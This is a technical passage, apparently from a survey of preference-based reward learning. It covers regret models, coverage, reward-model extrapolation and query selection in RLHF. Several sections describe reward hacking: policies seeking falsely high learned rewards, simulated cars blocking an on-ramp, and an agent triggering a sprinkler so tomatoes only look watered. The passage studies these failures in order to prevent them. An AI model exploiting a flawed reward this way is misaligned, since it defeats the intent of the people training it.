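In the task where each step costs 1, a two-step clip of an agent walking toward the goal and one of it walking away both have a sum of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Their regrets are 0 and 4, because each step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, counting the one needed to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the clip of the agent walking toward the goal 98% of the time, and most readers probably would choose it.

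Comparisons based on regret are also better for identifying optimal policies. Segments containing only optimal actions have zero regret and tie for first place, so a complete ranking reveals the optimal actions and therefore the optimal policies. This holds with or without noise, with segments of a fixed length, and with an unknown discount factor. If adding a constant to the reward changed the best policy, it would also change the regrets. In the gamble example, someone judging by regret prefers the gamble when x is 3, even after seeing it yield 0.

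The regret model requires more computation, because calculating regret means solving the task again for each candidate reward. The 2022 experiments used an approximation and a reward that was linear in a few known features. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand well.

To find out which model describes people better, the experimenters taught 50 people the rules of a delivery game, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed rewards, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more (a correlation of about 0.3). Regret describes people better, but a loss of 0.57 still leaves a lot of human choice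 unexplained. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people add up the rewards they see and extrapolate to what would happen next.

The mismatch can be harmless. If people choose by regret but the reward model assumes they choose by summed reward, it can learn the negative of each step's regret as the reward. Optimal actions then earn zero and all others earn less, so maximising this reward can still lead to the right policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, suggest that this explains some of their results.

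Their main idea was to influence how people form preferences rather than change the preference model. In the same delivery game, they showed people each segment's summed reward or regret, trained them to calculate it, or only reworded the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that a noise-free version of each preference model predicted, first for people who received none of these interventions and then for those who received one.

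| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training people in the same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training people, then changing the game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Without any help, people were closer to regret in all four experiments, and it was much easier to move them toward summed rewards than further toward regret. Just asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a ten-point shift. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, while the others had nine or ten. Each person gave dozens of answers, so the significance tests may overstate the amount of independent evidence.

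People trained to add up rewards did so more faithfully than an untrained group, but learning with the summed-reward model produced a good policy from their answers less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected the free constant was the cause, because they had built these segments from random actions and few pairs included a clip that ended early. They added 50 such pairs, labelled by a program using the ground truth. Learning with summed rewards then reached near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size, while learning with regret, which doesn't have this problem, changed little. That contrast makes it unlikely that the pairs helped only by adding correct labels. The experiment is a rare direct test of one cause of degeneracy with the others held nearly fixed.

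Many experiments can't detect a mismatch with human judgement because they use a program that adds up ground-truth rewards in place of a person. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares full trajectories rather than short simulated segments. The two preference models agree on full trajectories if these start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance.

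A richer model of how people choose can make the reward harder to identify. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) assumes that choices depend on reward, on how much attention a person pays, and on default leanings toward one option. It proves that any reward, with any levels of attention, can then explain the observed choices if the defaults are chosen to fit. More labels of the same kind therefore don't narrow down the reward. When a simpler model yields a unique reward, it does so partly because of assumptions about people that can't be checked from the comparisons.

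### Moving to a changed environment

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 in either state averages 1, and so does one that gives 5 for X and −3 for Y. Data that depend only on the expected value of actions cannot distinguish these two functions. If the action later leads to Y nine times in ten, the first function still averages 1, but the second averages −2.2.

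Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any choice of numbers, one for each state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and has those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. The data therefore don't constrain the expected reward wherever the dynamics differ. The result covers every data source that can be computed from the Q-function (the expected return for each state and action), and it requires rewards that can depend on the next state.

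This theorem doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of summed rewards, because the judge sees whether X or Y followed and the labels determine a separate reward for each. But the labels don't determine rewards for transitions that were impossible in training and become possible later. The theorem does apply to regret comparisons, since regret is computed from Q\* alone. The regret model is therefore better at identifying the best policy in one environment but offers a weaker guarantee in another. The free constant also becomes dangerous if all training runs had the same length and later ones can end early.

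### A few hundred labels

These theorems are more useful in practice when they show that something can't be determined. If unlimited data can't settle a question, a few hundred labels of the same kind can't either, but a proof that unlimited data would settle it doesn't establish how many labels are needed.

The gamble breaks even at x = 2, where the judge would pick x over 1 in 73% of trials. If x is 3, about 20 answers to that one question put the expected frequency two standard errors above 73%. If x is 2.1, it takes about 2,000. Both counts assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is exactly right. A dataset of 300 labels, each on a different pair, has no repeated answers from which to estimate these frequencies directly.

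With so few labels, a quantity that is determined according to the theorem can be as uncertain in practice as one that isn't. In the delivery game, when the researchers divided the 1,812 human preferences into sets of about 180 or more, both preference models always led to near-optimal policies, although the summed-reward model has no general guarantee of doing so. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help that model, and without them it did worse than acting at random. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often than the summed-reward model, but not every time, even though it is provably identifiable.

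The proofs also assume that every relevant pair gets compared, which is unrealistic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that comparisons identify differences in reward only over the behaviour they cover.

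## What happens where the training data hold few or no examples?

Comparisons don't constrain the reward of states they leave out, as with C in the earlier example, so the network has to extrapolate. Networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind, are piecewise linear, and their output continues in a straight line far from the training data. If people preferred the faster of two robot runs at every speed they saw, such a network may keep raising the reward as speed increases, even at speeds that would wreck the robot.

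Because training steers the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, the largest error matters more than the typical one. Suppose the errors in unfamiliar states are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 10 such errors averages 1.5, the largest of 100 averages 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 averages 3.9. A policy that can reach more unfamiliar states therefore tends to find one with a larger overestimated reward, and in a task with many steps it can stay there and collect that reward repeatedly.

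### Better samplers, worse rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, changed which behaviour the comparisons covered but kept the number of comparisons the same. Their "sampler" is the policy that trains alongside the reward model and supplies the segments for comparison. After reward learning, they froze the reward model and used it to train new policies, which they call "relearners", from random starting weights.

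The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a standard simulation of a flat, two-legged robot that learns to run. The ground-truth reward rises with forward speed and falls as control signals get larger, and a program used that reward to draw the labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Every run collected 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 50 rounds, between randomly chosen 50-step segments. Only the sampler's total training varied, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each amount of training, McKinney and colleagues trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each model.

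Samplers with larger training budgets performed better, as expected, but the relearners trained on the resulting reward models performed worse. Anyone who looked only at the samplers would have concluded that the extra training helped.

McKinney and colleagues attribute this to the mix of segments. After five rounds, a sampler has trained for 100,000 steps with the smallest budget and 800,000 with the largest, so with the largest budget nearly all the comparisons come after substantial training. The segments in the 8-million-step dataset they examined had mostly high ground-truth rewards, while those in a 1-million-step dataset covered the whole range. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and learns little about the transition from bad to good, where a new policy has to start.

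This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. Changing the budget changed the sampler, which changed the mix of segments. McKinney and colleagues did not, for example, add clumsy segments to an 8-million-step dataset to see whether the relearners recovered. The 50 relearners per budget also share ten reward models, so they amount to fewer than 50 independent results.

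It is also unclear which of two failures occurred. The learned reward might have a false peak, in which case a relearner would earn a high learned reward and a low ground-truth one. Or the learned reward might be highest for good running but not guide an untrained policy towards it, in which case both returns would be low. The relearning curves show only the ground-truth return, which would be low in either case, so they can't distinguish the two failures.

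In a smaller experiment, on a 10×10 grid where the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the corner to the right of its starting corner, extra sampler training did not significantly harm the relearners. Samplers and relearners both improved and then levelled off, with the relearners slightly ahead. Beyond 400,000 steps, the learned reward drifted further from the ground truth, on a measure that ignores scaling and potential shaping, but the relearners performed no worse.

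McKinney and colleagues suspect that a grid leaves little room for gradual decline, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails completely. In the grid, unlike in HalfCheetah, they also calculated the relearner's policy directly from the reward instead of training it by trial and error. Such a policy doesn't need the reward to guide it step by step, so only a false peak could have misled it. The contrast with HalfCheetah would fit with the HalfCheetah relearners lacking guidance, but the tasks differ in too many ways for this to be more than a hint.

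### A false peak in the next room

False peaks are easier to see in McKinney and colleagues' two-room task. A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20×20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so few comparisons involved the outside. Each run used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments, a tenth of them from an initial random policy.

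With a single reward model, the relearners' results varied widely across 20 seeds. Some did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The reward model had given some outside cells spuriously high rewards, and when one of these was higher than every reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward was to leave. McKinney and colleagues again calculated the relearners' policies directly, so poor policy training can't explain the failures.

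The false peaks in this task come from poor coverage combined with random initialization. The network's input is a list with a 1 for the agent's current cell and a 0 for every other cell. If no compared segment includes a certain cell, its input is always 0 during training, and the first-layer weights attached to it never change. The trained upper layers then compute the reward for that cell from weights that still have their random initial values.

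McKinney and colleagues removed the failures by replacing the single reward model with an average of five, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons and normalised before averaging. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. The five networks roughly agree where they have data, but their peaks elsewhere fall in different places and partly cancel. If the errors are independent, averaging five of them shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.45, and the largest of 100 errors from 2.5 to 1.1. A reward of 2 in a familiar cell would then be higher than the largest error, instead of lower as with a single model.

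An ensemble makes the policy less likely to seek out behaviour that the training data don't cover, though it adds no information about that behaviour. This is enough when the best behaviour lies inside the data. It wouldn't help if all five networks extrapolated in the same wrong direction, like the language reward models that all came to favour lists.

### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure coverage by comparing two visitation distributions, which record how often a policy reaches each state and action. Write d(s, a) for the probability that the policy being evaluated is in state s and takes action a at a given step, and d₀(s, a) for the same probability under the policy that produced the data. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them over all steps, states and actions:

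C = max d(s, a) / d₀(s, a).

Suppose an agent can enter room X or room Y, and the policy that generated the data enters X 90% of the time. The coefficient is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for a policy that always enters X. It is 1/0.1, or 10, for a policy that always enters Y, because that behaviour appears in the data a tenth as often as in the policy's own runs. If the data never include Y, this second coefficient is infinite.

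If the agent returns to the hall and chooses again for ten rounds, the coefficient for always entering Y is still 10, because one run in ten enters Y at each round. But only one run in ten billion enters Y every time. A coefficient based on the probabilities of whole trajectories would therefore be 10¹⁰, and a guarantee that depended on it would be useless.

People in RLHF judge segments or whole responses, not single steps, so it might seem that the larger coefficient is the relevant one. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the smaller one is enough, at the cost of a factor that grows only as a power of the number of steps. Two rounds are enough to show the idea. Because the total reward is a sum over rounds, the following holds even if a room's value changes between rounds:

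R(YY) − R(XX) = [R(XY) − R(XX)] + [R(YX) − R(XX)].

In the data, XX appears in 81% of runs, XY and YX in 9% each, and YY in only 1%. Comparisons among the first three are still enough to work out how YY compares with XX.

This works only if some runs make different choices in the first and second rounds. If half the data come from an early policy that always chose X and half from a later one that always chose Y, each choice appears in half the runs at each round, so the coefficient is only 2. But the only informative comparison is XX against YY. If YY is better by 1, Y could be worth 5 more than X in the first round and 4 less in the second, or the reverse. The best run is YX in the first case and XY in the second. The two reward functions predict the same preferences between the runs in the data but lead to opposite policies. RLHF datasets often combine behaviour from several stages of training,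 so this assumption deserves more attention than it usually gets.

The argument also fails if people don't judge a run by adding up the rewards for its steps. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) allowed rewards that depend on a whole run and data from arbitrary mixtures of runs. They proved that covering each step is not enough in that broader setting. This is compatible with the later result by Jia and colleagues, who assume additive rewards and data from a single policy.

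Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give an extreme case in which each run is labelled a success or a failure, and succeeds only if every step does. Although the coverage coefficient of the best policy is at most 2, the number of labelled runs needed doubles with each extra step. For a task of 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 runs to come within an eighth of the best possible success rate.

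A language model writes one token at a time, and its state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The state at the last token therefore contains the whole response, so, as Jia and colleagues point out, the step-by-step coefficient is essentially the same as the whole-trajectory one. This makes the favourable theorem most useful for robots and games, where many different histories lead to the same state.

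### Guarantees from a fixed dataset

For n comparisons collected in advance, Jia and colleagues bound the error in the learned reward difference between two policies, with high probability, by a constant times

H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √(C·L / n).

Here H is the number of steps, V is the largest possible total reward, C is the larger of the two policies' coverage coefficients, and L is a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates the learner chooses among. If C is ten times larger, the learner needs ten times as many comparisons. The exponential term makes the bound very loose if rewards have a wide range. Near-certain choices reveal little about the size of the gap, as with the corrected spelling and the corrected medical advice.

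The two policies that matter are the best one and the one that training produces. Nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, so an ordinary method that maximises the learned reward needs good coverage of every policy it might reach. In the hall example, the coefficient is therefore 10 even if the best policy is to enter X every time.

A more cautious approach, which theorists call pessimism, needs much less coverage because the data only have to cover the policy it is trying to match. Zhan and colleagues keep every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across that set, relative to a fixed baseline. If the data never include Y, the set contains reward functions that make Y terrible, so the method enters X. For additive rewards, Ren and Xie proved that a pessimistic method needs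 only step-by-step coverage of the best policy, with an error proportional to H²√(C/n) if other factors are fixed.

Pessimism doesn't recover the missing reward. If Y is the better room and nobody has compared it with X, the coefficient of the best policy is infinite, and the guarantee places no limit on how much worse the learned policy can be. The exact version of Zhan and colleagues' method is also computationally hard in general.

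All these theorems assume that the reward model can represent the ground-truth reward. When it cannot, training can fail even with complete coverage. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly from comparisons instead of training a separate reward model. The paper gives an example with three responses and unlimited comparisons, in which the policy is too simple to represent the correct reward. The policy must therefore make some errors, and how often each pair appears in the data determines which ones, so DPO can learn either the right preference or the opposite one.

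### Guarantees when comparisons keep coming

Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves can raise coverage during training. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of DPO that samples a new batch of responses from the latest policy each round. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter.

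Any method limited to comparisons from the starting model needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case to reach an error of ε, where C is a related coverage coefficient. With fresh batches, the number is roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C·ln(R/ε), where R is an upper bound on the distance between the target policy's parameters and those of the starting model. If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 comparisons without fresh batches and about 3,900 with them, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

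The first batch still needs about C comparisons because it comes from the starting model, and if it contains no good responses, the next policy has no basis for improving. The proof also covers only policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, apart from a constant for each prompt.

These results concern different policies from the HalfCheetah results, which they seem to contradict. In HalfCheetah, the dataset drawn from samplers that kept improving produced the worse reward model for new policies. Kim and colleagues ask whether the data cover the target policy, and the 8-million-step samplers probably increased coverage of good running. But the relearners started with bad running, which those datasets covered least. A dataset that is excellent for finishing the training of one policy can therefore be poor for starting to train another.

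Fresh data also doesn't always cover the responses that matter. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) consider one response worth 1 and two worth 0. They apply VPO, a published method that favours responses whose value might turn out to be high relative to a fixed baseline. If the baseline is the good response and it hasn't yet appeared in a comparison, the other two look promising because it is very uncertain how their values differ from the baseline's. VPO then samples those two and compares them with each other, which reveals nothing about how either compares with the baseline.

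If the largest possible reward is ten times the strength of the KL penalty, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays far from the best one for about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan avoid this delay by drawing one of the two responses to compare from the current policy and the other from the previous one.

### Repairing a reward instead of learning one

If no comparisons cover a region, something else has to determine its reward. In the method proposed in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, this is a rough reward function written by a person. The method, preference-based reward repair, adds a learned correction g to the written reward:

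r(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

The correction to the written reward starts at zero. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and its runs are compared with those of a separate reference policy to produce labels. The loss discourages any correction where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. Training pushes the policy toward behaviour that the current reward overrates, so the comparisons include that behaviour and the corrections lower its reward.

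All four test tasks had written rewards with known faults. In one, an agent had to water tomatoes in a grid, but visiting a sprinkler made all the tomatoes look watered. In another, self-driving cars earned reward for average speed and learned to block the motorway's on-ramp to keep slower traffic from joining. The other two involved pandemic restrictions and insulin doses. Programs with access to the ground truth supplied the labels.

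With nine random seeds, the repair method significantly beat every alternative in at least one round on each task except traffic. No alternative significantly beat it after the comparisons had begun. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and fitting a correction with the ordinary loss. New policies trained on the repaired rewards also did well in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, although much longer training made the insulin policy worse.

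The reference policies were usually imitations of human decisions or of sensible rules, but replacing them with randomly initialised policies left performance largely unchanged. The proposed explanation is that performance depends on how the reference policy covers the states and actions relative to the learned policy, not on how well the reference policy itself performs. The result is consistent with this, but the experiment varied the reference policy without measuring its coverage. Perhaps almost any contrast would work, as long as it shows that the learned policy's preferred exploit is worse than something else. A separate test supports the need for contrast. When half the comparisons paired two runs of the learned policy, early performance fell in the tomato and pandemic tasks, though the pandemic policy eventually did better.

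Using a poor reference policy also has limits. Under strong assumptions, including error-free labels based on regret, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference once it stops changing. This guarantee is weak if the reference is random. In a four-outcome example, the policy moves from a bad outcome to one that beats the reference, every later comparison confirms that ranking, and the policy never tries the best outcome. Li and Yan describe a similar problem with a fixed reference that nearly always gives a terrible response. Two good responses of different quality both beat it almost every time, so the labels hardly distinguish between them.

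The repair method's success also depended heavily on the written reward. When a randomly initialised network replaced it in the tomato task, the method didn't reach near-optimal performance. Comparisons can correct a mostly sensible reward that is too high in a few places, but a random function may also be too high for whatever the policy tries next.

### How well established is coverage as a cause?

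Missing comparisons can provably leave the best policy undetermined. How often they are the main reason for a bad policy is an empirical question. The clearest evidence so far comes from the two-room task, where false peaks appeared in the cells that lacked data and lowering them removed the failures. For HalfCheetah, coverage is the leading explanation but still needs a direct test. One could keep the sampler and the number of labels fixed, replace some segments of good running with segments of bad running, and train new relearners. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did something similar when they added clips that ended early to the delivery game.

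The evidence for language models is less direct. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to training the reward model on the starting model's responses and then using it to score responses from a changing policy. Its correction gives more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. With this weighting, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses and the policy reached a higher final reward, while ordinary training stalled early.

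The method used no new labels, so the gain can't have come from extra human information. A mismatch between the data and the policy is therefore a likely cause of at least some overoptimisation. But the weights are ratios of the same kind as those in the coverage coefficient, and they can only increase the influence of responses already in the dataset. The experiment supports the claim that thin coverage does harm in language models, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from responses with no counterpart in the data.

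## Does it matter which pairs people are asked to compare?

An agent records far more behaviour than people can judge, so a query selection rule decides which recorded segments they compare. The rule can only choose from what the agent has recorded, and Verma and Kambhampati suspect that uneven starting rewards make the early recordings less varied. The choice of pairs matters because the reward model is trained on those comparisons and has to extrapolate to other behaviour.

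The best question would be the one whose answer most improves the agent. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) call this improvement the expected value of information. Computing it is impractical because it would require averaging over every trajectory the retrained policy might produce, so researchers use simpler rules.

### How the rules score a pair

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by ensemble disagreement instead of drawing them uniformly at random. They trained three reward models on different resamplings of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

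Lee, Smith and Abbeel added entropy sampling, which keeps the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. If P is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment, the entropy is

H(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

The entropy of a predicted preference is 0 when the prediction is certain and ln 2, about 0.69, when the prediction is 50%. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also considers information gain, which is the entropy of several models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Information gain is high when each model's prediction is confident but the predictions conflict.

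These rules can lead to very different pairs, as the example of A, B and C shows. Suppose two reward models both give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but one gives C −5 and the other gives it +5. Suppose people have also compared A with a fourth behaviour, D, and split evenly, so both models give D a reward of 1.

| Pair | First model's prediction for A | Second model's prediction for A | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Entropy, first model only | Information gain |
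|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| A and C | 99.8% | 1.8% | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| A and D | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

Disagreement and information gain both select the pair A and C, the comparison that would show what C is worth. Entropy sampling with a single model selects A and D and ranks A and C last, because the model's prediction about C is almost certain, although no label supports it. More labels on A and D don't change the ranking, because people are evenly split on that pair and the entropy stays at its maximum. An entropy rule of this kind could keep selecting A and D forever and leave C's reward to chance.

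Choosing pairs by disagreement can miss errors that the models share. If both had given C a reward of +5, the rule would not have prioritised asking about it. This can happen, as it did with the language reward models that all came to favour lists. *UBP2* (2026) adds the average prediction for the first segment to the disagreement, which favours segments the models already rate highly. A and C then score 0.998, but so does a pair whose first segment has a 99.8% chance of winning according to both models, even though labelling that pair would provide almost no new information.

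### Small gains over random choice

The example suggests that choosing pairs by disagreement should easily beat choosing them at random, but it didn't in early experiments. Christiano and colleagues replaced disagreement with random queries on simulated robots (700 labels per run) and Atari games (5,500). They concluded that using disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, and called it a crude approximation. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to uniform sampling because the ensemble had not improved on it and had slowed down the reward model's updates.

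Disagreement did better in the next large comparison. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which simulated judges had one human failing at a time, such as choosing wrongly 10% of the time or giving more weight to the end of a clip. They tested several selection rules with PEBBLE on a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs each. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopted disagreement on the grounds that it had reliably produced the best policies in that comparison. However, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite the PEBBLE and Atari work as evidence that elaborate rules often barely beat random ones. Both readings can be right, since a rule can come first every time by a small margin.

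The margin may be small partly because three networks give only a rough estimate of how uncertain a reward is. Another possible reason is that the highest-scoring pairs in a batch can be near copies of one another, in which case the second label adds little to the first.

Entropy sampling has a further problem with human judges, because it selects pairs that are hard to tell apart. If two segments' summed rewards differ by 0.1, a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one only 52% of the time. Such pairs are a problem even for a judge who never errs, because always naming a winner makes a tiny difference look decisive. On the four-legged robot, B-Pref's policies did better when the simulated judge marked near-equal pairs as ties than when it always chose the better segment.

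Hu and colleagues propose another explanation. Disagreement and entropy measure how much information a label might add to the reward model, but that information may be about behaviour that is no longer relevant to the policy.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has left behind

Their first test was a navigation task on a flat square, in which an agent had to reach a goal in one corner as quickly as possible. The ground-truth reward was the negative of the distance to the goal. They ran PEBBLE with only eight comparisons of five-step segments. Every selection rule started with a random pair, and they plotted some of the later pairs against the area the current policy was visiting. Segments selected by uniform sampling or by disagreement typically lay outside that area. A third rule selected only recent segments, which lay inside it, and the agent learned faster.

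Drawing segments uniformly from everything recorded so far can overrepresent old behaviour. Suppose people label pairs in ten equal sessions, and the agent records the same amount of new behaviour before each one. The first batch then supplies all the segments in the first session, half in the second, a third in the third, and so on. Over all ten sessions, 29% of the compared segments come from the first batch and 1% from the last. A rule that uses only the newest batch would take 10% from each.

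The toy task used only eight comparisons, which makes it more a demonstration than a measurement, so the tests on three simulated walking and running tasks matter more. In those tests, Hu and colleagues calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the selected segments. The likelihood was low under PEBBLE's usual disagreement rule. Restricting the questions to recent behaviour, with no other change, raised both the likelihood and the policy's return.

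Hu and colleagues call their rule policy-aligned query selection. On most tasks it picks segments at random from the ten latest trajectories, whereas they list a selection buffer of 100 in their settings for PEBBLE. It also needs only one reward model, which saves considerable computation when the model is large. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the agent's whole record instead, performance on the walking and running tasks declined. But using only the newest behaviour isn't always best, because they suggest that a very small buffer is more likely to produce pairs of similar segments, which make uninformative questions.

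Their full method makes two other changes. Half the experience used to update the agent's estimates of return comes from recent trajectories, and each label also trains the reward model on 20 pairs of shorter clips cut from the same two segments. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with standard deviations, and a success rate for the door task.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Full method | Trained on ground-truth reward |
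|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Two-legged walker, walking | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 862 ± 128 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
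| Robot arm, unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |

The gain is large for the walker, especially with few labels. For the four-legged robot and the door, it is well within the spread between runs. The results in the table also reflect all three changes together. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, the query rule helped on its own, but they found that the method succeeded only when the rule was combined with the recent experience. A program supplied the labels in all these runs. In a small test on the cheetah with 100 labels from two people, the full method again did better than PEBBLE.

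### The current policy and the next one

In the HalfCheetah experiment by McKinney and colleagues, data dominated by good running produced reward models that trained new policies badly. This seems to make asking only about recent behaviour bad advice, but Hu and colleagues measured something different. They did not use their learned rewards to train new policies, so every return they report for a learned reward comes from a policy trained alongside the reward model.

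Their theoretical argument is also about that policy. Suppose the learned reward differs from the ground truth by at most ε on average over the states and actions the current policy visits. If the agent's estimate of its return under the learned reward is off by at most α, its error about the ground-truth return is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α.

The proof needs a visitation distribution that stays the same from one step to the next. Both averages cover only what the current policy does, so a reward function can satisfy the condition and still have absurd values everywhere else. In the navigation task, the reward learned from recent behaviour differed noticeably from the ground truth. It penalised detours more strictly, which made it a better guide for the agent at that moment.

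On some of the harder tasks, the full method at first learned faster than an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, but it stopped improving once the labels stopped. The learned reward may have been accurate only near the policies people had judged, but the result is equally consistent with a reward that was too noisy everywhere to support further progress.

Policy-aligned queries wouldn't necessarily spoil relearning, because the reward model keeps training on all its labels, including those from the early, clumsy stages. In the ten-session example, the rule takes 10% of its segments from the first batch instead of 29%, but it also gives an equal share to every stage between clumsy and skilled, and a relearner has to pass through those stages. The HalfCheetah samplers with the largest training budgets improved so much between rounds that few comparisons showed them running badly. The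 harm to relearners may therefore depend more on how much the policy changes between labelling sessions than on whether the queries concern recent behaviour. Freezing the reward models produced by each rule and training new policies on them would settle this.

There is also evidence that comparisons can work even when the pairs are far from the agent's current behaviour. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained policies to balance the preferences of several simulated judges, with a separate reward model for each. They drew every pair from the initial exploration phase, before the agent had received any learned reward. On a version of the cheetah task with two judges, the resulting policies earned more than 90% of the return of policies trained on the ground truth. The exploration phase was designed to reach varied states, and that variety seems to have been enough on this task.

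They also compared uniform sampling with an entropy rule that chose from ten times as many candidates. Over five seeds, the entropy rule did consistently but only modestly better. Segment length mattered more. With 300 comparisons per judge, 50-step segments eventually gave better policies than 35-step segments or single steps, although the shorter ones produced faster progress at first. The longer segments did better partly because each label covers more behaviour, since 300 pairs contain 30,000 steps with 50-step segments but only 600 with single steps. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time people needed to compare clips grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

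### Choosing responses for a language model to learn from

For language models, the rule usually decides which responses to the same prompt to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests this with responses from 30 open models to about 60,000 prompts. A small ensemble estimates each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate is, the rule picks two responses, and a large language model judges them. The experimenters use the comparisons to train a new reward model, which they score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Separately, they use the comparisons to fine-tune a language model with DPO, which they score on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality.

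The table gives the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark and averaged 0.506 on the other four.

| Rule | Pairs it favours | Reward model | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain outcome | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
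| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| DeltaQwen | A fixed large model against a fixed small one | +0.100 | +0.137 |

InfoMax most resembles the uncertainty rules used for robots, and it is again hard to distinguish from random choice for training reward models. The experimenters treat differences below 0.02 on that benchmark as insignificant. InfoMax did worse than random choice at fine-tuning. Rules that select pairs with a large gap between the responses did much better at fine-tuning, where 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The proposed explanation is that a strong response paired with a weak one gives a clearer signal than two good responses that the judge can barely tell apart.

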